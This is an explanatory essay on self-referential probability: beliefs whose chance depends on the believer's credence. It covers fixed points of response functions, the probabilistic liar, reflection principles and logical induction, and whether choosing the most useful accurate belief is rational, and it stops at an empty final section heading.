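# Beliefs that make themselves true: self-referential probability and when wishful thinking is rational

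## How can the probability of something depend on your belief in it?

Self-referential probability, a topic in epistemology (the theory of knowledge and belief) and decision theory, concerns events whose probability depends on how strongly someone believes they will happen. Most events are not like this. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) gives the example of Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change when astronomers predict its return. He contrasts this with a student who is convinced he will fail an examination and does badly partly because that belief leads him to spend his time worrying instead of studying.

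A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The *chance* of an event is its objective probability given how things stand, including what people believe. A fair coin has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads even if a gambler has a credence of 0.9 in heads. The gambler is wrong, and his credence doesn't affect the coin. The student's case is harder to describe because his chance of passing changes when his credence does.

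### The response function and its fixed points

Let x be a person's credence in some proposition. The *response function* f gives the chance of that proposition for each possible x. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use the term for the rule that links a published prediction to the outcome it causes, but the term also applies to unpublished beliefs.

For most propositions, f is constant. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, it is 0.7 for optimists and pessimists alike, so f(x) = 0.7 for every x. On a graph with credence on the horizontal axis and chance on the vertical axis, f is a flat line at height 0.7. It crosses the diagonal, where credence and chance are equal, once, at 0.7. That crossing is a *fixed point*, a credence x with f(x) = x, which means that the chance still matches the credence when someone holds it. When f is constant, the fixed point is the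 correct answer in the everyday sense.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves devised two cases in which the line is not flat. In Promotion, a woman is up for promotion under an insecure boss who prefers people without much confidence, and she is bad at hiding how confident she is. If her credence that she will get the job is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. At a credence of 0.9 her chance is only 0.1, and at a credence of 0.2 it is 0.8. The graph slopes down from top left to bottom right and meets the diagonal only at 1/2. In Leap, a man is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. His chance of landing safely equals his credence that he will, so f(x) = x. The graph lies along the diagonal, and every credence, whether 0.05 or 0.95, is a fixed point.

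In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber uses a thought experiment to explain why your credence should be a fixed point. A mind reader measures your credence in a proposition at a certain moment, then sets the proposition's chance to whatever f gives for that credence. You know the rule f, what your credence is, and that the moment has come. If your credence is 0.8 and f(0.8) = 0.3, then you are 0.8 confident of something whose chance you can work out to be 0.3.

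Reaber makes the argument more formal with the Principal Principle, the philosopher David Lewis's rule that, roughly, anyone who knows the chance of a proposition should have a credence equal to that chance. If your credence is c, you know that it is c, so you know that the chance is f(c). By the Principal Principle, your credence should be f(c). But your credence is c, so c = f(c).

The assumption that people can read off their own credences exactly is a strong one, as Reaber grants. Without it a weaker demand survives: your credence should equal the chance you expect on average, given your uncertainty about what your credence is. Either way, the argument can settle what to believe only when f has a single fixed point. When f has several, as in Leap, each of them passes the test. When f has none, no credence passes. A mind reader could arrange that by setting the chance at 0.9 for credences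 up to 1/2 and at 0.1 for anything higher, which makes the graph jump over the diagonal without touching it. (A graph without jumps cannot avoid the diagonal.)

### A pill that works only if trusted

AlexMennen (2018), in *When wishful thinking works*, offers a medical example: a placebo that cures even a patient who knows it to be a placebo, provided that the patient believes it will work. Some numbers make this easier to think about, though no clinical trial lies behind them. Let x be the patient's credence that the pill will cure her. For credences up to 0.3, the chance of a cure is 0.1. Between 0.3 and 0.7 the chance rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 from there on. In symbols:

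- f(x) = 0.1 if x is at most 0.3;
- f(x) = 2x − 0.5 if x lies between 0.3 and 0.7;
- f(x) = 0.9 if x is at least 0.7.

| Patient's credence in a cure | Chance of a cure | Credence compared with chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | too low |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | equal |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | too high |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | too high |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | equal |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | too low |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | too low |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | equal |
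| 1 | 0.9 | too high |

The graph is flat at first, then rises, then is flat again. It has three fixed points, where it crosses the diagonal. The lower flat section crosses at 0.1, the rising section at 0.5, where 2x − 0.5 = x, and the upper flat section at 0.9. Between 0.1 and 0.5 the curve is below the diagonal, so a patient's confidence in the pill is higher than the probability that results from it. Between 0.5 and 0.9 the curve is above the diagonal, so her confidence is too low.

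A doubter with a credence of 0.1 and a believer with a credence of 0.9 are therefore both accurate about the same pill. If a doctor gave it to a hundred patients of each kind, about ten of the doubters and ninety of the believers would recover, so neither group's results would suggest that it had misjudged its chances.

They are not equally well off. *Expected utility* is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a cure has value 1 and continued illness has value 0, the expected utility is the probability of a cure, which is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 at the three fixed points. At a fixed point, the patient and someone who knew f would calculate the same expected utility. Elsewhere they would get different answers. For example, a patient with credence 0.7 would put her expected utility at 0.7, while someone who knew f would put it at 0.9.

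### Four reasons why belief and probability can go together

A response function describes how the probability of a proposition varies with someone's credence in it, but not why. There are at least four possible reasons.

The most familiar way is for the belief to have a causal effect. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) gives the example of a teacher who believes that a pupil has great ability and therefore teaches him better or treats him more warmly, which causes him to do well. Biggs adds a counterfactual test: if the teacher had thought the pupil mediocre, she would have behaved differently and he would have done poorly. In the vocabulary above, f is not constant. The effect need not pass through a second person, since Biggs also counts the placebo response, in which a patient's expectation of relief brings relief. A belief can also make itself less likely to come true, as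 when the woman in Promotion causes her own disappointment by being hopeful.

A reliable predictor can produce the same pattern even if your belief does not influence the event. Reaber imagines a predictor who has foreseen your credence and already set the chance according to f. The proposition might even be about the past, which your present beliefs cannot affect. Reaber calls this "Newcombian" feedback, after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor decides what to put in a box by forecasting whether the player will take only that box or a second one as well. Reaber's impression is that your credence should be a fixed point here too, but he does not argue for this.

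In Greaves's case Arrogance, a man wonders whether he is arrogant. He takes a low credence that he is arrogant as a sign that he is, and a high one as a sign that he is not. On the supposition that he ends up with credence x, the probability that he is arrogant is 1 − x, which is the same formula as in Promotion, with the same fixed point at 1/2. But here his credence is only evidence about his character and does not affect it, and there is no predictor. The chance that he is arrogant is already 0 or 1, and f gives the probability that his evidence supports once he counts his own credence as part of that evidence.

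Finally, a sentence can refer to its own probability. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when your credence in it is below 0.5. If your credence is 0.2, the sentence is true, so your credence was much too low. If your credence is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so your credence was too high. This is a *probabilistic liar*, a relative of the paradox "this sentence is false", and AlexMennen gives it as a case where no assignment of probability can be right. But if a sentence is defined so that its true probability is one minus your credence in it, a credence of 1/2 is consistent. In both examples, the probability depends on your credence because of what the sentence means, not because of any process in the world.

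When the believer wants a particular outcome, it matters which of these is at work. If the patient came to trust the pill, she would be more likely to get well. But if the man in Arrogance talked himself into a credence of 0.9 that he is arrogant, he would be as arrogant as before, and his credence would no longer be good evidence of his arrogance. Philosophers disagree about the predictor case, much as they do about Newcomb's problem.

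### How the idea developed

The philosopher William James described a belief of this kind in his nineteenth-century essay "The Sentiment of Rationality". Lee (1999) reprints the passage in *Self-Verifying Beliefs*. A climber in the Alps is stuck in a position he can escape only by a dangerous jump. He has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can. Confidence would steady him enough to succeed, while doubt would make him hesitate until, exhausted and shaking, he jumped and fell. James concluded that the climber would be wise to believe what he wishes to be true. Leap is nearly the same scene with a number attached, although James considered only the extremes of confidence and fear, and did not discuss the credences in between.

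Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped to found game theory, argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the activity it predicts. He concluded that accurate public forecasting was impossible, at least with economic theory and statistics alone. In 1948 Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy, which he defined as a belief that is false at first but leads to behaviour that makes it true. His main example is an invented bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails. In a footnote he mentions the opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true.

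Merton's definition does not quite fit the pill. It requires the belief to be false at the outset, and there may be no fact about the patient's chance of a cure apart from how far she trusts the pill. Biggs met a similar difficulty in cases such as a clash between police and a crowd, and so prefers to call the initial belief "false or arbitrary", where "arbitrary" means that a different belief would have created a different reality. But Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is going on. The depositors, for example, think they have detected a weak bank, when in fact they have made it weak. A patient who knows the response function makes no such mistake, because she knows that her chance of a cure depends on her trust. The philosophical question is what she should then believe.

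In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a public forecast can be correct when the forecaster knows it will affect the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani studied the price of a commodity. In their model, as Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, suppliers form their expectations partly from a published forecast P, so the eventual price is p = R(P), and the forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Simon studied elections, where a published poll can draw voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing one (an underdog effect). Both papers found that a correct public forecast exists under fairly mild conditions. Palacio-Vera points out that to find one, the forecaster would need to know the whole of R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Perdomo (2025) notes in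 *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the 1954 papers left open how to compute such a prediction efficiently.

Reaber extended the question from published forecasts to private credences. In one of his examples, a person is about to ask a classmate, Laila, on a date. Laila can tell from his manner whether he expects her to agree, and she will say yes if and only if he does. Either expectation would prove correct, and Reaber calls the question of which one to hold the fixed point selection problem. He is inclined to think that there is no informative answer to it in the norms of rational belief. He goes a little further on public forecasts, suggesting that an honest forecaster who favours one candidate, and who could correctly predict any of several vote shares for that candidate, should presumably predict the largest.

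In a 2018 post, AlexMennen extends that thought to belief in general, crediting the idea to Scott Garrabrant. The post also lets f cover many propositions at once, so that it takes a set of probabilities and returns the probabilities that would be true if someone believed that set. AlexMennen argues that a person whose beliefs affect the probabilities should hold beliefs that form a fixed point of f. If there are several, the person may as well believe the one with the highest expected utility. For the patient with the pill, that means a credence of 0.9 that it will cure her.

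## Is there always a belief that comes out accurate once you hold it?

The patient with the pill has three accurate credences and the probabilistic liar has none because their response functions have different shapes. If the graph of a response function f has no jumps, at least one credence matches the chance that results from holding it.

### Why an unbroken graph meets the diagonal

Let g(x) = f(x) − x, so that g is positive where a credence is too low and negative where it is too high. A fixed point is a credence where g is zero, which means f(x) = x. Because f(x) is a chance, it lies between 0 and 1, so g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 0. If g is zero at either end, that end is a fixed point. Otherwise, g is positive at 0 and negative at 1. If f is continuous (roughly, you could draw its graph without lifting the pen), then so is g, and by the intermediate value theorem g must be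 zero somewhere in between.

We can use the same reasoning to find the fixed point. Suppose the insecure boss in Promotion barely notices mild confidence but reacts badly to a lot of it, so that the candidate's chance at credence x is 1 − x². At a credence of 0.5 her chance is 0.75, so 0.5 is too low. At 0.75 her chance is about 0.44, so 0.75 is too high, and a fixed point must lie between them. The midpoint, 0.625, gives a chance of about 0.61, so it is slightly too high. Each further step halves the range, and the midpoints approach about 0.618.

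### How much must belief matter before there is a choice?

Suppose f has two fixed points, a and b, with b the larger. Then f(a) = a and f(b) = b, so f(b) − f(a) = b − a. Between the two, the chance rises by as much as the credence does, so the average slope of f there is 1. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, f cannot have two fixed points, and a continuous f has exactly one. A person can choose between accurate beliefs only if, over some stretch, each extra point of confidence adds at least a point to the chance.

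That is a demanding condition. The original pill meets it because its chance of a cure rises twice as fast as the patient's credence between 0.3 and 0.7. A weaker pill might have a chance of 0.34 for credences up to 0.3 and 0.66 for credences from 0.7 up, with a straight line in between. Trust would still nearly double the chance of recovery, which would be remarkable for a placebo. But the slope of the middle section is only 0.8, and the one accurate credence is 0.5. A patient who talked herself into 0.9 would be overconfident, because her chance would be 0.66.

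A steep stretch is necessary for more than one fixed point, but not sufficient. Suppose the chance is 0.1 for credences up to 0.5, climbs to 0.3 by the time the credence reaches 0.55, and then stays there. The slope of the climb is 4, yet the only fixed point is 0.1, because the whole climb happens below the diagonal. But if a continuous graph crosses the diagonal from below with a slope above 1, as the original pill's does at 0.5, there are also fixed points on both sides of the crossing. Just to the left of the crossing the graph is below the diagonal, while at credence 0 it is on or above it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere further left. By the same argument, it meets the diagonal again further right.

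Promotion is at the other extreme, because confidence lowers the chance and so f has a negative slope. If such an f is continuous, exactly one credence is accurate, however strong the effect.

### Beliefs about several things at once

People usually have beliefs about many propositions, and the chance of one may depend on their credence in another. AlexMennen therefore lets f act on a *joint distribution*, which gives a probability to every combination of truth and falsity. Two propositions have four combinations (both true, only the first, only the second, or neither), and n propositions have 2ⁿ.

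Here Brouwer's fixed point theorem replaces the intermediate value theorem, which doesn't apply because there is no single line along which to look for a change of sign. A region is *convex* if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and *compact* if it is bounded and includes its boundary. By Brouwer's theorem, if a non-empty region of finite-dimensional space is convex and compact, every continuous function from the region to itself has a fixed point.

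Joint distributions form such a region. Each is a list of numbers that are never negative and add up to 1. The average of two such lists is another such list, so the region is convex. No number can exceed 1, so the region is bounded. It includes its boundary because a combination may have a probability of 0. For one proposition the region is a line segment, and for two it is a solid tetrahedron, with each corner representing certainty in a different one of the four combinations.

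The theorem fails without these properties. A flat ring is not convex, and rotating it a quarter turn moves every point. If nobody could have a credence of exactly 0, the region would lack part of its boundary. The function f(x) = x/2 would then have no fixed point, since 0 is the only number that equals half of itself.

A host invites Ann and Bob to a party. Ann's chance of coming equals the host's credence that Bob will come, and Bob's chance equals one minus the host's credence that Ann will come. If a and b are the host's credences that Ann and Bob will come, accuracy requires a = b and b = 1 − a, so both are 1/2. Because the guests decide independently, the host's credence in each of the four combinations of who comes must be 1/4.

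Brouwer's theorem does not establish how many fixed points there are or how to find one. The counterpart of the slope condition, that f always moves two different distributions closer together, rules out a second fixed point, because f would leave two fixed points the same distance apart. Reaber adds that the existence result extends to any finite number of propositions and times at which someone's credence matters, but infinitely many require extra conditions.

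### A sentence that no credence fits

Everything so far assumes that the response function is continuous. Without continuity, there may be no credence that comes out accurate once you hold it. The probabilistic liar, "my credence in this sentence is below 1/2", is an example. Its response function is 1 for credences below 1/2 and 0 for all others, so its graph drops past the diagonal at 1/2 without ever touching it.

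The same function can describe a simplified everyday case. Campbell-Moore (2021), in *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*, imagines a traveller who worries about her passport unless she is at least 50% confident that she will remember it. She remembers it if she worries and forgets it otherwise. She knows this, so any credence she adopts gives her a reason to abandon it.

Even a small suspicion of being in such a case can rule out an accurate credence. In another of Campbell-Moore's examples, a golfer is 99% sure that a shot is normal and has a 50% chance of success. She gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that she will succeed if and only if her credence in success is below 1/2. If her credence is below 1/2, the probability of success is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. Otherwise it is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. The graph is almost flat, but it drops by 0.01 exactly where it would have met the diagonal,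 so no credence matches the resulting probability. This depends on the normal chance being so close to 1/2. If it were 0.3, a credence of 0.307 would be accurate.

If more confidence never lowers the chance, then f has a fixed point no matter how many times it jumps upwards. Let s be the smallest number that is at least as large as every credence x with f(x) ≥ x. For each such x, f(s) ≥ f(x) ≥ x, so f(s) ≥ s. Since f never decreases, f(f(s)) ≥ f(s), so f(s) is itself one of those credences and cannot exceed s. Therefore f(s) = s. In an all-or-nothing version of Leap, for example, the jumper succeeds if his credence is at least 1/2 and falls otherwise. The graph jumps upwards at 1/2, and both 0 and 1 are accurate. So cases in which no belief is accurate need a point at which a little more confidence makes the hoped-for event abruptly less likely, and these are not cases of wishful thinking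 in the usual sense.

### Do such drops occur in real life?

In his work on election forecasts, Simon thought that response functions would normally be continuous, and Reaber takes up this idea. It is appealing for an electorate because, although each voter may react to a poll at a sharp threshold, different voters have different thresholds. If a million voters each switch at a different point, each switch moves the vote share by a millionth, so the graph has no jump large enough to matter.

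For a single person's credence, Reaber argues from the limits of measurement. A real device cannot reliably distinguish a credence of 0.5 from one that is very slightly higher, so it cannot reliably give the two credences different chances. If you are sure that the mind-reader has this limitation, f must be continuous. A reader who could never distinguish neighbouring credences could follow only a constant rule, but Reaber avoids this problem by defining f(x) as the chance you expect if your credence is x, not a chance the reader sets exactly. However, the argument works only if you are sure of the reader's limits, and you might reasonably have some doubt about them.

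People also don't know their own credences exactly. If you knew yours, you could tell the mind reader, who would then have an exact measurement. Without that knowledge, you can only be held to a weaker requirement, that your credence equal the chance you expect on average. For the liar, a credence of 1/2 meets this requirement if you think your credence is equally likely to be on either side of the threshold. Reaber isn't fully reassured, because you can't control how your introspection goes wrong, and its errors may not be the kind that let you meet the requirement.

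One of Reaber's two examples that need no exact measurement is a brain scanner that responds with a delay. It starts glowing somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8 as your credence in a proposition rises, and stops somewhere between 0.3 and 0.2 as your credence falls. At an unannounced moment it freezes with a pop. If it is glowing then, the chance of the proposition will be about 0.1, and otherwise about 0.9. While the scanner is dark, you have a reason to be confident, but as your confidence rises it lights up, and you have an equally good reason to doubt. Reaber tentatively suggests that a rational credence would swing up and down until the pop, although he can't say what new information would set off each swing.

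The other example, A Guessing Game, needs no brain scanner. Someone will ask you later whether your credence in a proposition at a moment t was more likely to have been at most 1/2 or above it. If you answer "at most 1/2", she sets the proposition's chance at about 0.9. If you give any other answer, or refuse to choose, she sets it at about 0.1. You plan to answer honestly, and you have no clock to tell you when t arrives. If you settle on a low credence, you can foresee that you will report it and that the chance will be high. A high credence defeats itself in the same way. To avoid this, your credence would have to be near 1/2 as t approaches and then move towards 0.9 or 0.1 once you know your answer. It isn't obvious what would cause that change, since you may learn nothing new about what your credence was. Reaber worries that this could be a dilemma for agents much like us.

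Continuity guarantees that some belief is accurate at a given moment, but not that you will have a reason to keep it. A mind reader might measure your credence twice, finding x and then y, and set the chance at |x − y|. This function is continuous, and if you plan to hold the same credence throughout, only 0 is accurate. But once the first reading of 0 is in, the chance is simply y, so any second credence will be accurate and accuracy gives you no reason to stay at 0. If you expect to drift to 0.6, a credence of 0 was wrong to begin with.

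### Filling the gap

AlexMennen proposes using Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which John Nash also used to prove that games have equilibria, to handle functions with jumps. The theorem extends Brouwer's to functions that return a set of values instead of a single one. It requires the graph to include its boundary, and each set of values to be non-empty and convex.

The liar's graph needs two changes to qualify. Its top section runs up to 1/2 but doesn't include 1/2 itself, because the sentence is false there. The first change closes the graph by adding the missing endpoint, so that the function returns both 0 and 1 at 1/2. These two values alone are not a convex set, so the second change adds every value between them, forming a vertical line from the bottom of the graph to the top. The diagonal crosses this line at 1/2, which is therefore a fixed point of the repaired function.

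Taken literally, the repair still fails, because someone who knows that her credence is exactly 1/2 can deduce that the sentence is false. But it makes sense if she is slightly unsure of her own credence. Suppose that when she aims at a credence c, she ends up with c plus an undetectable random error, equally likely to be anything from −0.01 to 0.01. If she aims at 0.49 or lower, the sentence is certainly true, and if she aims at 0.51 or higher, it is certainly false. In between, its probability falls in a straight line. The error turns the jump into a steep slope that meets the diagonal at 1/2, where the sentence's probability equals the credence she aims at.

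A different threshold requires a different aim, so for "my credence in this sentence is below 0.8" she should aim at about 0.794. Her credence then lands below 0.8 about 79.4% of the time, so the sentence is about as probable as she takes it to be. This partly answers Reaber's worry about inconvenient errors, because she doesn't need to control the shape of the error if she knows it and can adjust her aim. The remaining mismatch is no larger than the error itself, which is why AlexMennen calls the results "pseudo-fixed points".

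### Being unsure of your own credence by a hair

Two works in mathematical logic make this picture precise, one with an infinitesimal error and the other with a small one. Both start from a problem with introspection, the plausible principle that if your credence in a sentence is x, you should be certain that your credence is x. Campbell-Moore (2016) points out in *Self-Referential Probability* that this principle contradicts the axioms of probability once sentences can refer to their own probabilities. The liar, which is true exactly when your credence in it is below 1/2, shows the contradiction. If your credence is some x below 1/2, you are certain that it is x, so you are certain that the liar is true, and your credence is 1. If x is 1/2 or more, you are certain that the liar is false, and your credence is 0.

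"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", a 2013 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, weakens the principle just enough. Let P be a probability assignment to the sentences of a language that can talk about P. Their *reflection principle* requires that whenever P gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, P also gives probability 1 to the statement that the sentence's probability lies strictly between a and b. P therefore specifies its own values to any finite precision, but not exactly.

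Under the reflection principle, the liar, now stated as "P gives this sentence a probability below 1/2", must have probability exactly 1/2. If its probability were lower, P would give probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to the sentence, which is a contradiction. If its probability were higher, P would give probability 1 to that fact, and therefore probability 0 to the sentence, which is also a contradiction. At exactly 1/2, P gives probability 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and does the same for any narrower range around 1/2, but no such range settles whether the probability is below 1/2. P can therefore consistently give probability 1/2 to its being below 1/2, as the sentence requires. Christiano and colleagues used an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that some P satisfies the axioms of probability and the reflection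 principle for all sentences at once.

Their result shows that P exists but does not provide a way to compute it. "Logical Induction", a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a procedure that a computer could in principle run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day, treating each probability as the market price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The procedure sets prices so that no trader in a very broad class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

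For each day n, consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 1/2". If the prices were repeatedly well short of 1/2, those sentences would be true, and a trader could keep buying shares for less than half their payout. If the prices were repeatedly well above 1/2, the sentences would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. So the prices must converge to 1/2. A trader who bought at any price below 1/2 and sold at any other would bring back the liar paradox, so Garrabrant and colleagues require orders to vary continuously with prices. They then use Brouwer's theorem to show that suitable prices exist. The market's estimates of its own prices can be slightly off on any given day, but the error shrinks over time.

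Both constructions must limit self-knowledge, and restoring even a modest amount would bring the contradiction back. In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie found a version of the paradox that, as Schechter explains in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, assumes only that a thinker is more than 50% confident in the right answer to whether her credence in the liar is below 1/2. If it is below 1/2, she is more than 50% confident that it is, which makes her more than 50% confident in the liar. If it is 1/2 or more, she is more than 50% confident that the liar is false, so her credences in the liar and its negation add up to more than 1. The P of Christiano and colleagues avoids this by assigning a probability of exactly 50% to the right answer.

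Schechter's own paradox requires even fewer assumptions. Let L be the sentence "the rational credence in L is 0". Schechter's principle is that, for any claim A, we should give a credence of 0 to the combination "A is true, and the rational credence in A is 0", since it would be strange to put any trust in a claim together with the statement that it deserves none. When A is L, the two halves of the combination are equivalent, so the rational credence in L is 0. But that is what L states, so we have proved L, and a sentence with a proof should not have a credence of 0. A thinker who is uncertain about their own rational credence could avoid the contradiction by having a credence of 0.001 in L and giving the same probability to the rational credence in L being 0. That is consistent, but it breaks Schechter's principle. He allows that rejecting the principle may be the best response, but thinks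 it would mean giving up on any rule that ties rational credences to opinions about which credences are rational.

### What if you know exactly what you believe?

The repair does not help someone who knows her credence exactly, since she can always tell which side of the threshold it is on. Caie responded to his paradox by questioning whether rational credences must obey the probability axioms. One standard argument for the axioms is that, for any credences that break them, some alternative is more accurate in every possible world. According to Caie, a believer should consider only the worlds that could be actual if she had the credences in question.

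In the case of the liar, a believer can be more accurate if her credences in the liar and its negation add up to more than 1. We can measure the inaccuracy of each credence by its squared distance from the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0, and add the two scores. If she has a credence of 1/2 in both, the liar is false and the total is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. No pair of credences that add up to 1 does better. But if she has a credence of 1/2 in the liar and 1 in its negation, which add up to 1.5, the total is only 1/4, because the liar is still false and her credence in its negation is perfectly accurate.

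Campbell-Moore finds that Caie's standard can demand much more than this. Depending on the sentences involved, it can require negative credences, different credences in logically equivalent sentences, or a failure of introspection. Its requirements also change with the inaccuracy measure used. She rejects the standard and suggests that believers should judge possible credences by how accurate they look from their present ones. Caie would also revise the Dutch book argument, which defends the probability axioms on the ground that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Campbell-Moore replies that in self-referential cases people shouldn't bet according to their credences. This seems right for the liar, because credences in a sentence and its negation that add up to 1.5 are better explained as a way of gaming the score than as an opinion about the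 world.

Her own accounts replace the single number. In one, a sentence gets a range of probabilities, but some ordinary laws of probability fail, and even "the liar sentence is true or it is not true" does not receive probability 1. Another uses sets of probability functions, and the 2021 chapter develops that approach for cases like the forgotten passport. A set of credences is stable, roughly, if applying f to every member gives the same set back. For the passport, the set {0, 1} is stable, because f turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The golfer's stable set is {0.495, 0.505}.

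Some functions have no stable set in this simple sense. Suppose f(0) = 1 and f(x) = x/2 for every other credence. A stable set could not contain 0, because f never returns 0, and it could not contain a positive number, because each application of f halves the positive members. Campbell-Moore solves this by allowing a set to include the limits that its members approach, so that {0, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ...} counts as stable. She proves that every f, continuous or not, then has at least one stable set. However, a function can have too many. In Promotion, where 1/2 is perfectly accurate, {0.2, 0.8} is also stable.

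Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, also uses sets of credences, but takes the whole set to represent a definite attitude, suspended judgment, whereas Campbell-Moore takes it to be indeterminate which credence in the set the person has. On Bowen's view, a rational person who understands the liar sentence declines to be more confident in it than in its negation, less confident, or equally confident.

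Reaber objects to any answer of this kind. A believer could always adopt the whole range from 0 to 1, which contains every possible chance, but philosophers usually defend imprecise credences for people who don't know the chances. Someone who adopts the range while understanding the rule f, and how it treats imprecise credences, can work out the exact chance but refuses to adopt it. Bowen discusses a closely related difficulty, known as a *revenge problem*, in which someone can answer each solution to the liar by writing a new liar about that solution. Here the new sentence might be "I have a low credence in this sentence, or I suspend judgment about it". Suspending judgment makes this true, so the person should be confident of it instead. Bowen answers that the person's attitude to the new sentence should be indeterminate, and represents this by a set of sets of credences. Bowen accepts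 that a further sentence can mention indeterminate attitudes, and that the solution must then keep going up another level without end.

Reaber concludes that an idealised agent, with exact credences and perfect knowledge of them, can face a real dilemma in which no credence is rational. One proposal is that the agent should at least minimise the gap between credence and chance, but there may be no smallest gap. If f(0) = 1/2 and f(x) = x/2 for every other x, the gap can be as small as you like without ever being zero. Even where a smallest gap exists, as for the golfer at 1/2, Reaber sees no merit in choosing it, because a small known difference between credence and chance is as irrational as a large one. Another proposal is to relax the rules whenever they are impossible to follow. He replies that the agent would still be violating the axioms, ignoring evidence, or disregarding a known chance,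 and that calling this rational only changes how the word is used.

Reaber's conclusion is the most convincing of these for agents who know their credences exactly, but no human does. The debate continues, and the University of Bristol lists an April 2026 chapter by Campbell-Moore, "Epistemic Dilemmas, Undermining Scenarios and Determinate Recommendations". The dilemma doesn't arise for a patient who wonders whether to trust a pill. Greater confidence never lowers her chance of recovery, so an accurate belief exists even if her response function jumps.

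## If several beliefs would each come true, may you choose the one you want?

The patient with the pill has three accurate credences to choose from: 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If a cure is worth 100 to her and continued illness 0, they give her expected utilities of 10, 50 and 90. AlexMennen writes that "you get to pick" which fixed point is the right one.

We can set out the reasoning behind this answer in five steps:

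1. It is rational to hold a credence only if it matches the chance that results from holding it.
2. For this patient, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 match, and no other credence does.
3. No other standard of rational belief favours one of these three over the others.
4. If the standards of rational belief leave several credences open, a person may choose among them by their consequences.
5. The consequences are best at 0.9.

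So the patient may have a credence of 0.9. The general policy, the *best fixed point rule*, is to hold the fixed point with the highest expected utility.

AlexMennen judges the fixed points by accuracy and so treats them as equally good, but accuracy may not be the only standard. Many philosophers think a rational belief must also rest on evidence, and most of the dispute is about this requirement. The argument also assumes that people can choose what to believe, which is far from obvious.

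Even so, the rule is much stricter than ordinary wishful thinking. A gambler's chance of winning the lottery is the same whatever he believes, so there is only one fixed point, and he must hold it however much he wants the money. With the weaker pill, the patient's credence may not exceed 0.5, even though more confidence would help her. With the original pill, she must stop at 0.9, because a credence of 1 would be overconfident. The strength of her wish makes no difference. If a cure were worth 10,000 to her, the three expected utilities would be 1,000, 5,000 and 9,000, and 0.9 would still have the highest. When the event is unwelcome, the rule favours a low credence. Someone under a hex that makes people ill only if they fear it, with the same response function, should have a credence of 0.1 that it will work.

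### Accuracy first, then usefulness

The researcher Abram Demski has developed the idea into a decision theory called FixDT, short for "fixed-point decision theory", a name he credits to Garrabrant. Standard decision theory starts with an agent who already has a probability for everything. Demski points out that this causes trouble when, say, magic works only for people who believe in it. An agent who starts out doubting the magic is stuck with her doubt, and one who starts out trusting it was merely lucky. In FixDT, the agent therefore starts with a response function, which is her view of what would happen under each set of probabilities she might adopt. She then settles on one set, p, subject to two constraints:

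- the *epistemic constraint*: p must be a fixed point, so that f(p) = p;
- the *instrumental constraint*: of all the fixed points, p must be one with the highest expected utility, as calculated from p itself.

The agent applies the epistemic constraint first and can't trade it against the instrumental one. Suppose the patient's chance of a cure would be 0.9 whether her credence were 0.7 or 0.9. If trust were tiring, she might prefer 0.7, but the epistemic constraint rules it out because it is not a fixed point. A constant response function has only one fixed point, so the instrumental constraint makes no difference to which credence she may adopt.

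FixDT also turns AlexMennen's "may as well" into a requirement. A patient who stays at 0.1 is accurate, but she gives up 80 units of expected utility for nothing, which makes her irrational according to FixDT. This criticism is fair only if she can compare all the fixed points and select one. Demski assumes the agent can do this, for example by exhaustive search. A patient who started from a hunch and kept correcting it would have no choice to make. From 0.4 she would move to 0.3 and then to 0.1, while from 0.6 she would move to 0.7 and then to 0.9.

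The response function in FixDT is the agent's own view of how her beliefs affect the world, and she may be mistaken. If the pill does nothing and the patient thinks it responds to trust, she can satisfy both constraints and still be badly wrong. Langton (2004), in *Intention as Faith*, considers a man who believes in God because he wrongly thinks this belief would make itself true. His belief is irrational by an externalist standard, on which a rational belief must be reliably connected to the truth. It may be rational by an internalist standard, on which only what goes on in his mind counts, because his way of forming it can be seen as aiming at the truth. Langton also distinguishes beliefs that make themselves true from beliefs that merely produce evidence for themselves. Faith might give a believer experiences that seem to confirm it without affecting whether God exists. The best fixed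 point rule applies only when belief changes the chance.

### Velleman's epistemic freedom

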